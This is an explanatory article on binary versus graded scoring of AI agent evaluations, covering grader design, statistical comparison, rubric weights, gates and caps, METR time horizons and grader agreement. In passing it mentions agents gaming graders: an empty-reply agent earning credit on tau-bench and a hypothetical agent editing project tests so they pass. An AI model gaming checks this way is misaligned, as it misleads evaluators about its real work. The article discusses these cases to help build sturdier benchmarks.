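# Binary and graded scoring of task success in AI agent evaluations

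## From an agent's run to a number

In an agent evaluation, an AI agent attempts a set of tasks and a grader scores each attempt. The agent is usually a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, in a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The score can be binary, marking the attempt as a success (1) or a failure (0), or graded, measuring how much of the task the agent accomplished, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers and researchers average these scores to compare models and to decide whether a change to an agent has helped, and binary and graded scores can lead to different conclusions.

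### The parts of an evaluation

A task consists of an instruction and some criteria for success. The agent works on it inside an environment: a copy of a website, say, or a virtual computer, or a company database full of invented customers. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to final submission. (Names vary. The word for a run in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the maker of the Claude models, is "trial", as it is in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes.)

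Every run produces a transcript, which records what the agent wrote and which tools it used, and a final state of the environment. The transcript and the final state can conflict. In an example from Anthropic, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the database may hold no reservation.

The grader is the program, language model or person that scores the run, using the transcript, the final state or both. Programs are fast and reproducible, but they can reject good work that arrives in an unexpected format. Language models are better at grading open-ended work, but they may score the same run differently a second time. Human experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators mostly use them to check the automatic graders.

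A faulty check can greatly distort a score, whether the scoring is pass/fail or gives partial credit. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader required "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". It scored 95% after fixes to the grading and a move to a less restrictive scaffold (the software around the model). Faulty checks can also inflate scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns only empty replies succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, because some of those tasks are deliberately impossible and the grader accepts inaction.

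*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate evaluation, with results on both measures. It tested 32 language models on mazes, alone and in pairs. The main mazes are six-by-six grids. In a paired run, each agent receives a copy with about half the cells hidden, but the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents have to find their way to the exit by talking, and must agree on every move before they make it. The run ends when an agent says a set completion phrase, or after 50 turns. Because the agents may describe positions however they like, no simple program can read the route off the transcript. Instead, a third language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1, extracts the agreed moves, and a program checks that route against the real maze.

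### One run, two scores

Suppose a grader runs five checks on a support agent handling a refund: whether the agent verified the customer's identity, found the right order, applied the refund policy correctly, issued the refund, and sent a confirmation. If the agent does the first four but closes the conversation without sending the confirmation, it passes four of the five checks.

If the checks count equally, the graded score is 4/5 = 0.8. Under pass-or-fail scoring, where success requires passing all five, the same run scores 0.

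A run counts as a success if its graded score is at or above a cutoff. Here the cutoff is 1, so the refund run's 0.8 becomes 0. Applying a cutoff is known as dichotomizing. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work, uses a lower cutoff of 0.95. The refund run would still fail at that cutoff but would pass at 0.8.

Binary scoring gives the refund run the same score as a run in which the agent crashed on the first step. Anthropic recommends partial credit because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but never issues the refund is better than one that fails immediately. But the graded score loses information too. With equal weights, a run in which the agent did everything except pay the customer would also score 0.8, though the customer would not consider the two runs equally good.

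Real benchmarks work much like the refund example. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from a command line, applies one set of checks to each run and summarizes the results both as a strict pass and as a weighted share of the checks. The two summaries can differ widely. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), which covers research tasks, agents still passed 52 to 66% of the test cases, on average, in runs with a binary outcome of 0. The maze study found a starker difference when Davidson and colleagues paired gpt-4.1-mini with a copy of itself. The mean weighted outcome (their graded score, the share of the shortest route that the agents covered) was 0.39, and the success rate was 0.01. A reader needs both figures to see that these agents got more than a third of the way on average but almost never succeeded.

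### From many runs to a comparison

One run per task is weak evidence, because agents behave differently on each attempt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With identical settings, the model Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. Across all the configurations, the gap between best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of two or three points between single runs may therefore be luck.

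Evaluators collect many runs over many tasks, then make three separate choices: how to score each run, how to average the scores over runs and tasks, and which test to use on the difference between two agents. People tend to confuse these choices, but an evaluator can average either graded scores or binary outcomes, by any of several methods, and can test either kind of average.

The same run results can produce very different numbers depending on how they are combined. If an agent succeeds in all eight runs of one task and fails both runs of another, pooling the ten runs gives a success rate of 0.8, while averaging within each task first, so that the tasks count equally, gives 0.5. The two methods agree when every task has the same number of runs. Results also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its runs and gets three attempts at a task, the chance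 that all three succeed (pass^3) is about 42%, and the chance that at least one does (pass@3) is about 98%. Evaluators report both pass^k and pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An average score can estimate either, but the estimate for the wider population needs wider error bars because the benchmark's questions are themselves a sample.

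*Reward Engine* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, takes a careful approach to testing a new agent against a baseline. It subtracts the baseline agent's score from the new agent's score on each task, which removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. It then resamples the tasks at random 200,000 times to measure how much the average difference varies. One of its benchmarks has tasks in two languages, so there it resamples groups of related tasks, because two translations of a task are not independent evidence.

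### Measuring agreement

Before comparing agents, an evaluator may want to know whether the scores depend on who did the grading. For binary outcomes the usual measure is kappa, which is agreement beyond what luck would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would give. Cohen's kappa is for two graders. Say that they label 100 runs and agree on 90. If each labels half the runs a success, they would agree on about 50 by luck, and $\kappa = (0.9 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.8$. If instead each labels 90 of the 100 a success, luck gives 82 agreements and kappa falls to 0.44, although the graders still agree on 90 runs. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

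Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more graders by averaging over pairs of them. Suppose three graders label ten runs, and half of all their labels are successes. They are unanimous on eight runs and split two to one on the other two. Only one of the three pairs agrees in a two-to-one split, so the observed agreement is $(8 + 2/3)/10 \approx 0.87$. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5, so kappa is about 0.73.

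Graded scores need a different measure of agreement, since two graders who give the same run 0.78 and 0.80 have not really disagreed. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. If the true scores of different runs have a variance of 0.09, and the graders' scores for any one run vary around its true score with a variance of 0.01, the ICC is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9.

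The ICC can also describe the agent instead of the graders. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) split the variance into differences between tasks and inconsistency across repeated runs of the same task. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, they found ICCs from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) explains that an ICC used this way is the reliability of a single run, and that the average of several runs is more reliable. By the standard formula, if one run has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of 0.8.

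### Comparing two agents

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same ten tasks and A scores higher on nine. If neither agent were better and a fair coin toss decided which scored higher on each task, a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time. This probability, about 0.02, is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no true difference and every other assumption in the calculation holds. By convention, a difference is "significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

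*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the other assumptions matter. A may have won nine of the ten tasks because it is better, but it may also have done so because the tasks are near-copies of one another, or because someone made twenty comparisons and published this one. The p-value is also not the probability that the agents are equal, because its calculation assumes that they are.

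A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of values that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. In the maze study, gpt-4.1 paired with a copy of itself had a success rate of 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.28. Over many studies, if the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals computed this way contain the true value, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. Such misreadings are common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews one survey in which only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers rejected all six of the misreadings put to them. Comparing two intervals by eye is also risky, since they can overlap even when the difference between the two estimates is statistically significant.

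Researchers often measure the size of a difference with an effect size, because neither the p-value nor the word "significant" gives it. One such measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If two agents have mean scores of 0.60 and 0.50 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, d is 0.4. A large difference can fail to be significant even when a smaller one is. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) compares human raters with AI judges on 15 tasks. On one task, with three human raters, the humans' mean was about one and a half standard deviations below the AI's (d = −1.49), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). On another, with six human raters, the difference was smaller (d = −1.00) but significant (p = 0.002).

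That three-rater comparison probably lacked enough power, the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. In the ten-task example, A has to win at least nine tasks to reach significance. If A really is better and would win 70% of all such tasks in the long run, the chance of that is only about 15%. With 100 tasks, the same test would detect the difference about 98% of the time.

A non-significant result therefore does not show that two agents are equal. If A wins eight of the ten tasks, the p-value is 0.11. The data fit equality reasonably well, but they fit a large advantage for A better. Even people with statistical training often mistake non-significance for equality, though how the results are reported makes a difference. In research that Lytsy and colleagues cite, 39% of Australian university students took non-significant results to mean "no effect" when they saw test results,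 compared with 13% when they saw confidence intervals.

Binary and graded scores of the same runs can support different conclusions. *Bank-World* (2026) gives agents 25 banking tasks in a single-turn setting, runs each model eight times on each task, and reports both the mean score and the rate of full passes. After correcting for multiple comparisons, it found support for a lead of OpenAI's Sol over Anthropic's Opus in mean score but not in full-pass rate. Sol's lead over xAI's Grok had support on both measures. These results don't show that Sol and Opus are equally good at finishing the job, because the full-pass rates may be too noisy to tell them apart.

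## How graded scores are built

The meaning of a lead in mean score depends on how agents earn points. Some evaluators measure how close the agent got to a goal, some count the checks it passed, and some weight the checks and add penalties for serious failures.

### Distance to the goal

Davidson and colleagues chose mazes for their study of collaboration because agents can describe the same maze in many equally good ways, while a program can easily verify a route. An agent can also solve a maze alone, which gives a baseline for each model. In the main experiments, about 30% of the cells are walls, and the shortest route takes seven to nine steps on average.

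The maps are made of text symbols, with question marks for hidden cells. The agents make one move at a time, and the game ends if they step into a wall. They also have to agree on how to name cells. In one run between two copies of grok-3, the first agent used (row, column) coordinates and the second used (column, row). The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in both systems, so the agents had no early sign of the mix-up. They then disagreed about which cells were open.

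The weighted outcome compares the distance left at the end with the distance at the start:

$$\text{weighted outcome} = \frac{a-b}{a}$$

Here $a$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and $b$ is the distance to the goal from the agents' last valid position. (The sentence that defines the measure in the paper attaches the letters the other way round. That must be a slip, since a pair that reached the goal would then have $a = 0$ and the formula would divide by zero.)

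Suppose the shortest route is 8 steps. A pair that ends 6 steps from the goal scores (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25. A pair that never moves scores 0, and a pair that reaches the goal scores 1. If a pair wanders down a side passage and ends 10 steps from the goal, it scores (8 − 10)/8 = −0.25.

Davidson and colleagues also compute success rates, but they use weighted outcomes in their main results to get "a continuous evaluation signal". Several of the weaker models almost never finish a maze with a partner, so their success rates are all near zero, whether they usually get most of the way or get lost at the first turn.

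Robotics researchers had faced the same problem, and *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommended a measure called SPL (success weighted by path length). A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, so an agent that walks 16 metres where 8 would do scores 0.5. A later variant, SoftSPL, replaces the success-or-failure factor with progress towards the goal. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports SoftSPL because it also gives information about unsuccessful runs.

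The progress term in SoftSPL is close to the maze formula. In the version that *Teledrive* (2024) uses for a telepresence robot, it is

$$1 - \frac{d}{\max(l, d)}$$

where $l$ is the shortest route and $d$ the distance left. With $l = 8$ and $d = 6$ this gives 0.25, the same as the weighted outcome. With $d = 10$ it gives 0, where the weighted outcome gives −0.25. The floor at zero affects averages. If one pair ends 6 steps from the goal and another ends 10 steps away, their mean is 0 under the maze formula and 0.125 under the SoftSPL version.

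Negative scores make sense if moving away from the goal is worse than standing still, which isn't obvious. A pair that has explored a dead end may know more about the maze than a pair that hasn't yet agreed on its first move, but the first pair gets the lower score.

The formula also treats every step of the route as the same amount of progress. Anderson and colleagues addressed part of this problem by recommending that distance be measured along the shortest walkable path, since an agent can be very near its goal in a straight line but have a wall in the way. But even steps along the right path can differ in difficulty. Davidson and colleagues observed that successful models generally share what is on their maps in the first few turns. This is arguably the hardest part of the task, but it adds nothing to the score until an agent moves, whereas two lucky steps in the right direction add 0.25.

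Finally, the score depends only on where the route ends. Two copies of claude-opus-4.1 reached the goal of one maze after visiting almost every open cell and using all 50 turns. The formula gives that route a score of 1, the same as the most direct route, whereas SPL would have given it a much lower score. Crashing doesn't lower the score either. A pair that takes six correct steps out of eight and then walks into a wall scores 0.75, the same as a pair that gets equally far and stops.

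### Counting checks

Progress on most office work can't be measured as a distance, so evaluators break the task into checks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) does this for KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject on the live web and turns its findings into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has four to nine checkpoints, which are milestones such as a finished title slide. Each checkpoint has several evaluation steps, which the grader marks as correct or incorrect. The average task has about 25 evaluation steps.

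Say a task has $C$ checkpoints, and checkpoint $j$ has $S_j$ steps, of which the agent gets $k_j$ right. Gill and colleagues compute four scores from these numbers:

- Success rate (SR) is 1 if every step in the task is correct and 0 otherwise. For a single run this is the binary outcome with a cutoff of 1.
- Average successful checkpoints (ASC) is the share of checkpoints with every step correct: $\frac{1}{C}\sum_j \mathbb{1}[k_j = S_j]$.
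- Average checkpoint fraction (ACF) is the fraction of correct steps in each checkpoint, averaged over the checkpoints: $\frac{1}{C}\sum_j k_j/S_j$.
- Step fraction (SF) is the fraction of correct steps in the whole task: $\sum_j k_j / \sum_j S_j$.

As an invented example, suppose a user wants a slide deck about five city parks, and the agent produces this:

| Checkpoint | Steps | Correct | What the agent got right |
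|---|---|---|---|
| Title slide | 2 | 2 | The topic and the presenter's name |
| Park slides | 10 | 2 | Five slides, with bold headings |
| Pictures | 4 | 3 | One per slide, on the right, with a credit |
| Summary slide | 4 | 1 | It comes last |

The success rate is 0 because 12 steps are wrong. One of the four checkpoints is complete, so ASC is 0.25. ACF is (1 + 0.2 + 0.75 + 0.25)/4 = 0.55, and SF is 8/20 = 0.40.

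This agent hasn't put a single correct fact about a park into the deck, and the pictures may show the wrong parks, so a user would have to start again. It earned all its credit from steps that need no research, yet it has more than half the possible score on one of the measures.

Comet, Perplexity's AI browser and the best performer on KNOWS, made one slide deck that scored 0.54 on ACF and 0.59 on SF, but Gill and colleagues judged it practically unusable because its layout was messy. The deck scored only 0.14 on ASC, so in this case the stricter measure reflected its usability much better.

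Each of these formulas weights the steps, even if it only counts them. In the parks example, each of the two title-slide steps contributes 1/8 = 0.125 to ACF, and each of the ten steps for the park slides contributes 1/40 = 0.025, so typing the presenter's name adds as much to the score as five correct facts. Under SF, each step contributes 0.05, so the name counts as much as one fact, which still seems generous.

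Gill and colleagues rank SF as the loosest of the partial measures, though they add that it is about as strict as ACF. But all seven agent setups they tested had a lower overall SF than ACF. Comet, for example, had an SF of 64.7%, an ACF of 70.0%, an ASC of 35.4% and a success rate of 2.7%. This happens when agents do worse on the checkpoints with many steps, which count for more in SF.

Counting steps also makes sense only if the steps are comparable, and they often aren't. Checks of spatial layout and images make up only about 14% of the steps in KNOWS, so a deck can lose most of its visual quality and keep most of its step fraction. The steps are not independent either. Of Comet's 124 failures on one class of structural checks, 84 come from a single seed task in which it built a deck without the requested slide structure. One mistake can therefore make an agent fail many more steps than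 an equally serious mistake elsewhere.

### Weights, gates and caps

An evaluator who thinks some checks matter more than others can weight them explicitly. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 programming tasks written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal. Each task requires a change to a real codebase, and the engineer who wrote the task also wrote its grader. A grader typically has about ten criteria, with weights that add up to 1.

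Two further rules can override the weighted sum. A gate is a condition that carries no weight but must hold, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and a run that fails any gate scores 0. A blocker is a criterion that the author has marked as essential. If a run fails a blocker, its score can't go above a cap, for example 0.60. With criterion scores $c_i$, weights $w_i$ and a cap $\kappa$, the score of a run is

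$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if no gate fails but a blocker does} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In an invented example, a task asks for a way to cancel scheduled jobs. Cancelling a waiting job has a weight of 0.50, cancelling a running job 0.25, and reporting the result to the user 0.15. The last criterion, that no other job gets lost, has a weight of 0.10 and is a blocker, so failing it caps the total score at 0.60.

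An agent that meets every criterion except the blocker has a weighted sum of 0.90, which the cap cuts to 0.60. An agent that only cancels waiting jobs has a sum of 0.50, which is already below the cap and stays unchanged. If an agent meets all four criteria but has edited the project's tests to make them pass, it scores 0.

The cap discards some information, much as a cutoff does. If a change fails the blocker, raw sums of 0.65 and 0.90 both become 0.60. The designers accept this because a change that loses other people's jobs shouldn't score well for its other merits.

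Vrdoljak and colleagues give a practical argument for partial credit. They tested seven models, running each one five times on every task. Four of the models (Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and Gemini 3.8 Flash) earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so pass-or-fail scoring would put all four within three percentage points of each other. With partial credit, their mean scores range from 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini is clearly ahead of the other three.

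The argument is reasonable but limited. The benchmark's designers chose tasks that are difficult for current models, which pushes success rates towards zero, so partial credit adds more here than it would on easier tasks. Even so, partial credit separated only Gemini from the group, as the other three models score between 32.2% and 33.5%, too close to rank. The scores also don't show whether Gemini's lead matters to a project's maintainer, who would presumably reject nearly all of these changes.

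Failed blockers lowered the scores of 274 of the 3,495 runs, and failed gates set another 80 to zero. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5, the top model, would score 3.7 points higher, and GPT-6 Astra, in second place, 2.9 points higher. Vrdoljak and colleagues say that the rules take the most points from the strongest models because those models have more credit to lose. This is mostly right, but Grok 4.6, in last place, also lost 2.9 points. The seven models would rank in the same order without the rules.

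Such rules can drastically affect scores on single tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues' clearest example of what the gates catch is a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a task-queue library. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0 in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the weakest models overall, averaged 75.6%.

The benchmark also guards against unearned credit. Before a task is used, its grader must give exactly 1 to the author's own solution and 0 to both the untouched code and a change that only adds comments. This rules out credit for doing nothing, which the agent with empty replies received on τ-bench, but not credit for doing only the easy parts. For 42 of the tasks, the authors therefore also wrote lazy or do-nothing solutions and checked that these score low.

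Other benchmarks apply the same idea more or less strictly. *Bank-World* sets the score to zero if a run fails any mandatory requirement. In its single-turn tasks, the main decision and the actions that go with it are both mandatory and together carry 50 to 60% of the score, so a run should score either 0 or at least 0.5. This makes the graded score behave rather like a binary one.

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, uses uneven weights. An agent loses far more points for leaking personal information or breaking a fixed budget than for a cosmetic slip. The stated purpose is to stop an agent from making up for an unsafe action by completing many routine sub-tasks. However, an unsafe action can lower the score only by its weight. If a leak has a weight of 0.3, an agent that does everything else correctly still scores 0.7, whereas a gate would reduce its score to 0.

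### How much the weights matter

Someone has to choose the weights, even if they are equal, and usually no measurement can show that the choice is right. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two answers name the capital of France, and the wrong one scores higher under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing line. In another example, three overlapping criteria all reward an answer for the same recommendation, and it beats a more informative answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks.

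One way to set the weights of the criteria in a graded score is to ask a language model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair, and calculate the weights from the answers. The model compares each pair twice, once in each order, and conflicting answers count as a tie. The criterion judged more important should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. With only two criteria and a multiple of 3, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With more criteria, there is usually no set of weights that matches every comparison exactly, so the method computes the set that best represents all of them (the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons).

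On six benchmarks of paired answers, the preferred answer scored higher more often with these weights than with equal weights. Someone still has to choose the multiple, and a multiple of 1 makes the weights equal.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as a claim about importance that evaluators can test against an expert panel's judgment. One of its tests measures how much of the score an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. When all the weights are positive, the most it can keep is 1 minus the smallest weight of any core criterion. In the job-cancelling example, the blocker has a weight of 0.10, so without the cap a run could fail it and keep 0.90.

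Weights can also reduce the credit for easy steps. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria at four levels of importance. When all of them apply, saving the file in the right format is worth 0.08% of the score and getting the final calculation right is worth 10.36%. *MBABench-2.0* also identifies criteria that an agent can meet mainly by leaving existing material alone, and predicts that these will separate strong agents from weak ones less well.

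If the weights are partly arbitrary, one would like to know whether the results depend on them. Several benchmarks have checked this by recomputing their rankings with other weights. They compare the old and new rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties,

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2 \times \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

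Nine models form 36 pairs, so if two neighbours swap places, τ is 1 − 2/36 ≈ 0.944.

In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, each criterion is worth 1, 3, 5 or 10 points, based on professional judgment. The paper also reports results under several other scales, including one that squares the points to 1, 9, 25 and 100 and so greatly favours the most important criteria. It then triples the weight of each category of criteria in turn. In every case, the rank correlation (τ) with the original ranking was at least 0.944, and no model moved by more than one place.

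*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) bases half of each agent's score on automatic checks and half on ratings of the agent's reasoning, a split it calls "a defensible default". Four other weightings left the three agents in the same order and changed their scores by less than 1.5 points. The unchanged order would be stronger evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the weighting if more agents had been tested.

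The ranking in *RubricAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, is more sensitive to how its criteria are weighted. The benchmark has two tiers of criteria, "consensus" and "differentiating". Giving the differentiating criteria three times the weight of the consensus ones hardly changes the ranking (τ = 0.96). Giving the consensus criteria double weight lowers τ to 0.73, though Claude still comes first. If only the consensus criteria count, τ falls to 0.60, meaning about a fifth of all pairs of agents change order, and GLM replaces Claude in first place.

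## Why evaluators reduce graded scores to pass or fail

If a run must pass every check to count as a success, evaluators don't have to defend a set of weights for the checks, because the weights don't affect the result. The weights matter again if a run can pass with a score below 1. Evaluators also reduce scores to pass or fail because some statistical models take successes and failures as input, graders agree more often when they have fewer grades to choose from, unfinished work may be useless to the person who asked for it, and success rates are easy to compare. These are good reasons to report a success rate, but weaker reasons to discard the graded scores.

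### Models that expect successes and failures

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, tracks their progress using the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. The 170 tasks took people between one second and 30 hours, and each agent attempted each task about eight times.

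Many of these tasks have only two possible outcomes. Where a task has a graded score, METR first turns it into a success or a failure with a cutoff that represents human performance on that task. It then fits a logistic curve for each agent:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to complete a task and $p$ is the agent's probability of success. The fit estimates $h$ and $\beta$ for each agent. When $t = h$, the expression in brackets is zero and $p$ is 1/2, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. On the graphs in METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, $h$ is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer.

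The formula is easier to read as odds, $p/(1-p) = (h/t)^\beta$. Suppose an agent has a horizon $h$ of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 1. On a task with a length $t$ of 15 minutes, its odds of success are 60/15, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. The probability falls to 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. For example, this agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

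The curve needs binary outcomes less than it seems to. In a March 2026 post about the model, METR explains that the fit picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that maximize a weighted sum, over all tasks, of

$$S \log p + (1-S)\log(1-p)$$

where $S$ is the agent's observed success rate on the task. If the agent succeeds in six of its eight runs, $S$ is 0.75. If all eight runs have a graded score of 0.75, an evaluator could enter the same number and would get the same curve. The error bars would still work as well, because METR computes them by resampling task families, tasks and runs, and it can resample graded scores in the same way.

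With graded scores, the meaning of $h$ changes to the task length at which the agent's average score is 0.5. An agent that does half of every one-hour task but never finishes one could then have a "50% horizon" of an hour.

When Kwa and colleagues at METR repeated their analysis with graded scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of nearly two hours, compared with about one hour under binary scoring. The repeat analysis also used slightly different data processing, so the scoring may not account for the whole difference. OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run trend under both scoring methods.

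Kwa and colleagues think graded scoring gets more information out of RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, each rated at eight hours. This is plausible, since most of the models they tested score at or near zero on RE-Bench under binary scoring. GPT-4o succeeded 0% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4%. But the researchers also think graded scoring overstates the time horizons of recent models, because averaging half the points is easier than matching a human half the time. It probably also overstates the speed of progress, because the longer tasks are more likely to have graded scores.

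The first objection is partly about definitions, because the two horizons measure different things. The second seems more serious because it concerns mixing the two kinds of score. An average of 0.5 on a short task means that half the runs succeeded, but on a long task it may mean that every run got half the points. A single curve through both has no clear interpretation, whereas a cutoff at least gives every task the same kind of outcome.

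The choice of a logistic curve also affects the results, however. METR's March 2026 post tries a range of alternative curves, some of which are fitted by minimizing squared errors and so don't require pass-or-fail scores. Across the reasonable alternatives, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5. The logistic fit can also lower an agent's horizon when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The agent's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, which made it cross 50% at a longer task length.

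*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR still uses the measure, and its November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes time-horizon diagnostics.

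### Agreement between graders

People often defend binary grading on the grounds that graders agree more when they use it. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest numbers on this. Its benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 grading criteria, all written by human experts. Human annotators and three language models graded reports by three commercial research agents, from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, and marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

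To measure agreement between the models and the humans, Sharma and colleagues use macro F1. For any one grade, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{times both gave the grade}}{\text{times the human gave it} + \text{times the model gave it}}$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over the grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. With three grades, macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57, depending on the model and the agent. With two, it was between 0.72 and 0.76. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

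The two-grade figures come from counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Merging grades this way can raise the number of matching verdicts but never lower it. Two graders who already agreed still agree, and if one chose "partially" and the other "not", they now count as agreeing even though neither changed their judgment. Macro F1 usually rises too, though in principle it can fall.

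An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A human and a model grade the same 100 criteria:

| | Model: satisfied | Model: partially | Model: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: satisfied | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Human: partially | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Human: not satisfied | 4 | 8 | 18 |

F1 is 0.78 for "satisfied", 0.29 for "partially" and 0.64 for "not satisfied", so macro F1 is 0.57. If "partially" is merged into "not satisfied", both remaining grades have an F1 of 0.78. Macro F1 therefore rises to 0.78, even though every judgment is the same.

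Graders also agree by chance more often when there are fewer grades. Two graders who chose among three grades at random, using each equally often, would have a macro F1 of about 0.33. Merging two of the grades would raise that to 0.50, a gain of 17 points. The gains in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* are between 16 and 22 points. Chance may not explain all of those gains, since its effect depends on how often the graders use each grade, but gains of this size are very weak evidence that binary grading is better.

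Sharma and colleagues also added short examples to the criteria, which did affect the verdicts and raised macro F1 by 1 to 4 points. Having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points. Differences like these, measured with the number of grades held fixed, are much better evidence of the quality of the grading.

Macro F1 also ignores the size of a disagreement, so it is a poor fit for scores with partial credit. If "partially satisfied" earns half a point, confusing it with "satisfied" changes the score by half a point, while confusing "satisfied" with "not satisfied" changes it by a full point. In the invented table, the model's credit for a criterion differs from the human's by an average of 0.21 points with three grades and 0.22 with two. By this measure, the binary scores are no closer to the human's than the three-grade scores are, despite their much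 higher macro F1.

The middle grade can be informative even when graders often disagree about it. In the table, the model marks 60% of the criteria that the human considers unmet as "not satisfied", but only 30% of those the human considers partly met, and merging the grades discards that difference.

The three agents scored 67.7%, 66.4% and 56.6% with partial credit, and 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7% without it. The order is the same and the gaps are slightly wider without partial credit, so the claim about discriminative power holds for these agents. However, this is a weak test because it covers only three agents, two of them nearly tied.

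Another problem with finer numerical scales is that a language model's score can depend on the numbers it has to choose from. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen scales, keeping the criteria and the rest of the prompt the same. They converted all scores to a range of 0 to 100 and used the 0 to 5 scale as the baseline. Across the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores differed from the baseline by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20.

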